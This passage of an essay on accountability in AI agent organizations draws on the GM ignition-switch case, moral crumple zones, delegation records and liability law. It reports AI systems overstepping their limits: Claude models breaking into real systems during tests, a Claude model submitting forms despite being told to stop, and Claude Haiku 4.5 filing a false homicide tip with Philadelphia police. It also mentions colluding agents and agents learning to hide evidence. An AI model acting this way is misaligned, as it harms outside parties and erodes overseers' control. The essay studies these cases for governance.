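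Poor records made the fault harder to trace. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. In 2006, an engineer approved a stronger switch but did not change the part number. Investigators later noticed that newer cars did not have the problem, but they could not explain why, since the records showed the same part throughout. An outside expert working on a lawsuit found the change in 2013 by comparing an old switch with a new one.

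An AI organization's logs solve the problem of the missing notes, but the organization can still repeat the mistake with the part number. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, or a developer edits an agent's instructions and keeps the same label, the log will not show the change. Every entry should therefore identify the exact version of the model, instructions and tools.

GM dismissed 15 employees after the inquiry, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The company bore the consequences even though nobody could fully trace its internal decisions.

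### Blaming the nearest person

When many contributions lead to an accident and nobody can sort them out, blame may fall on the person who was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

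In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Elish's idea fits this case only partly, because the driver had some control. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash. But they also criticized Uber's safety management and its failure to guard against driver inattention, which is predictable when people monitor a machine that rarely requires intervention.

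A person who approves an AI organization's actions can easily be blamed for actions they had no time to check. Someone who has to approve 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too short to check any of them properly. If one turns out badly, the log will still show that a human approved it, even though the approval provided little oversight. The person would do better with fewer, more consequential approvals, enough time to read the evidence, and authority to stop the work.

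A company can shift blame onto agents too. It gives up nothing by attributing an accident to "the model", because the model has no reputation or money to lose. The company may even retire the agent and leave in place the instructions, permissions and deadlines that caused the accident.

### Who can be named, who knew and who could act

How blame and knowledge are distributed depends on the organization's structure. Suppose a user asks an AI organization to prepare refunds but to send none before approval, and some refunds go out anyway. The table compares five structures in this case. The comparison is inferred from the theory and experiments on each structure, since they were not all tested on the same fault.

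| Structure | Easiest to name | Had the information | Could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator with sub-agents | The orchestrator | The orchestrator knew the limit; the sub-agent knew what it was sending | The orchestrator, or the sub-agent if its brief stated the limit |
| Deep hierarchy | The agent at the top | The top knew the limit and the bottom knew the action | Any layer in between, if it compared the two |
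| Functional pipeline | The last function, which sent the money | Each function knew its own step | Whoever tests the whole process |
| Divisions | The division's lead agent | Members of the division | The division, or headquarters if it reads the logs |
| Flat group | Nobody in particular | Possibly everyone | Anyone, though each may leave it to the others |

With a single orchestrator, blame falls mostly on one agent, but knowledge of what happened may be spread across the team. In the Fermat run, a lead with a million-token context window could have held only 0.05% of the team's output at once. After a failure, an overseer could immediately identify the lead as responsible but learn almost nothing from it about the cause.

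A deep hierarchy spreads the knowledge over more layers. But in the office tasks that Xu and colleagues tested, most of the lost constraints disappeared at the first handover, when the top agent failed to pass on what the user had specified. In those cases, the agent that is easiest to name also had the information and could have acted. This would not hold if a sub-agent had received the constraint and broken it.

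In a pipeline, the last function, much like the person in a moral crumple zone, tends to get the blame because customers see its work. In a division, one small group handles the whole task, so the group that gets the blame is more likely to know what happened. But it can keep what it knows to itself, as Wells Fargo's retail division did. In a flat group, everyone may have seen the warning, but diffusion of responsibility may keep anyone from acting on it.

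An organization can test its arrangements for accountability before anything goes wrong. For each kind of consequential action, it can write down who would answer for a mistake, then check whether that party would receive the relevant facts in time and have the power to stop the action. These checks correspond to Thompson's two excuses, ignorance and lack of control. If the party fails either check, it would be better to send it the facts or give it the power to intervene than to appoint somebody more senior, which would probably make matters worse.

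### Recording who delegated what

A record of each delegation would help an investigator answer these questions afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines good delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, limits and intentions. It lists the features of a task that should affect how an agent delegates it, including how easy the result is to verify and whether it is reversible.

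An organization could turn this list into a short form that accompanies every brief. The form would state who delegated the task, who accepted it, what the recipient may do, which limits apply, how somebody will check the result, and which actions are irreversible. In the refund example, an investigator who found the user's limit on the orchestrator's form but not on the sub-agent's would know where the limit was lost.

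Tomašev and colleagues warn that long chains are especially risky because of what organization theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. If every agent accepts any request that does not clearly violate a rule, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor." Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is doubtful in context and to challenge it or ask a person. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that current training does not reliably teach agents to do this.

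They also propose stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible tasks, such as trades or deletions. A firebreak is presumably a point in the chain where responsibility can no longer be passed on, so somebody has to accept it or the work halts. Since agents cannot bear the consequences of a mistake, every chain of delegation in an AI organization should lead back to a named person or company.

Records matter between companies as well as between agents. During Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real-world systems three times. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A written record of which company had to cut the connection, and which had to confirm that it was cut, might have prevented the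 misunderstanding and would at least have made the fault easier to assign.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes governing the agents through a governance graph, a formal set of rules that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The system would monitor agents as they work and use rewards and sanctions to make following the rules each agent's best choice. The paper argues that training alone cannot guarantee that agents will follow the rules, partly because agents that behave well individually may collude when they interact.

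The rules on evidence are the most useful part for tracing. If an organization decides in advance what to record and who reviews it, investigators do not have to rely on memory where notes are missing, as they did at GM. The sanctions are more doubtful. Like Groves's payment rule, they may have no effect on an agent that has already drifted. They also depend on correct attribution. If a tracer identifies the right agent 70% of the time, three in ten sanctions would fall on the wrong one. Agents trained with these sanctions might also learn to leave less evidence. Suspending a permission until a person has reviewed the case would be safer than training on the tracer's output.

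### How the law divides liability

An AI agent cannot legally owe compensation, so any compensation must come from the people and companies involved with it. The developer makes the model, the deployer offers or runs a system built on it, and the user gives that system tasks. One company can fill all three roles.

Deployers are generally responsible for what their systems tell customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Under a uniform law that nearly all US states have adopted, software can also bind a company to a contract that no person has reviewed.

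Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the harm or that others share the fault, so tracing the fault remains important.

Developers can be liable for defective products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This gives developers a reason to keep good logs. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost data, but not every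 loss a business might suffer. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI.

In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination case against the software company Workday to proceed on the plaintiff's argument that Workday's screening tools made it an agent of the employers that used them. The judge did not decide whether Workday was liable, but the ruling suggests that a supplier may share liability when a customer hands over part of a decision.

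Users remain responsible for their own duties. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties, which do not apply yet, could make moral crumple zones less common, because a company could not appoint an overseer who has no power to intervene.

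An injured outsider does not need to know which sub-agent went wrong if one company ran them all. Tracing the fault matters more when several companies supplied the models, tools and instructions, since each may try to pass the cost to another, and contracts often decide who pays. It also matters for prevention, because a company can pay compensation without knowing what to fix.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

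An organization can be accountable for something it has not noticed. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. On July 18, 2026, one of those pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, saying that it might have information about a case.

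The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably took up little of the investigators' time. But Anthropic did not notify the police until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports the police's complaint that nobody had told them for months. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," and the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families."

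Claude's submission of the form was the last event in a chain, and without it the police would have received no tip. Before that, somebody designed a task that required the model to act on pages nobody had chosen, and somebody gave it access to the live internet, where a form on a police site works like any other. Using saved copies of the pages, or blocking submissions, would have prevented the tip whatever the model decided. If the instructions allowed Claude to submit forms, the main fault lies in the authority it received, but if they told it to stop before submitting, Claude shares more of the blame. Anderson describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website despite being told to stop first.

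By the earlier comparison, Claude had the most information when it acted, since it had just read the page and written the false statement, and it could have stopped. The researchers could have changed the task but apparently did not know about the tip. The police had the tip but no way to know that an AI had sent it. Only the agent's log contained both the tip and the fact that an AI had sent it, until Anthropic found the record and made the call.

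Legal responsibility is unusually simple here because Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so no supplier or customer could share the blame. Criminal responsibility would be much harder to establish, because Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to people who know they have no information to give, and it seems no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

Having one obvious accountable party did not lead to fast detection. Someone reading random samples could easily have missed a single form among many harmless ones. A rule that alerted a person whenever an agent submitted anything to a police or government site would have been far more likely to catch it the same day. Anthropic responded more broadly by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
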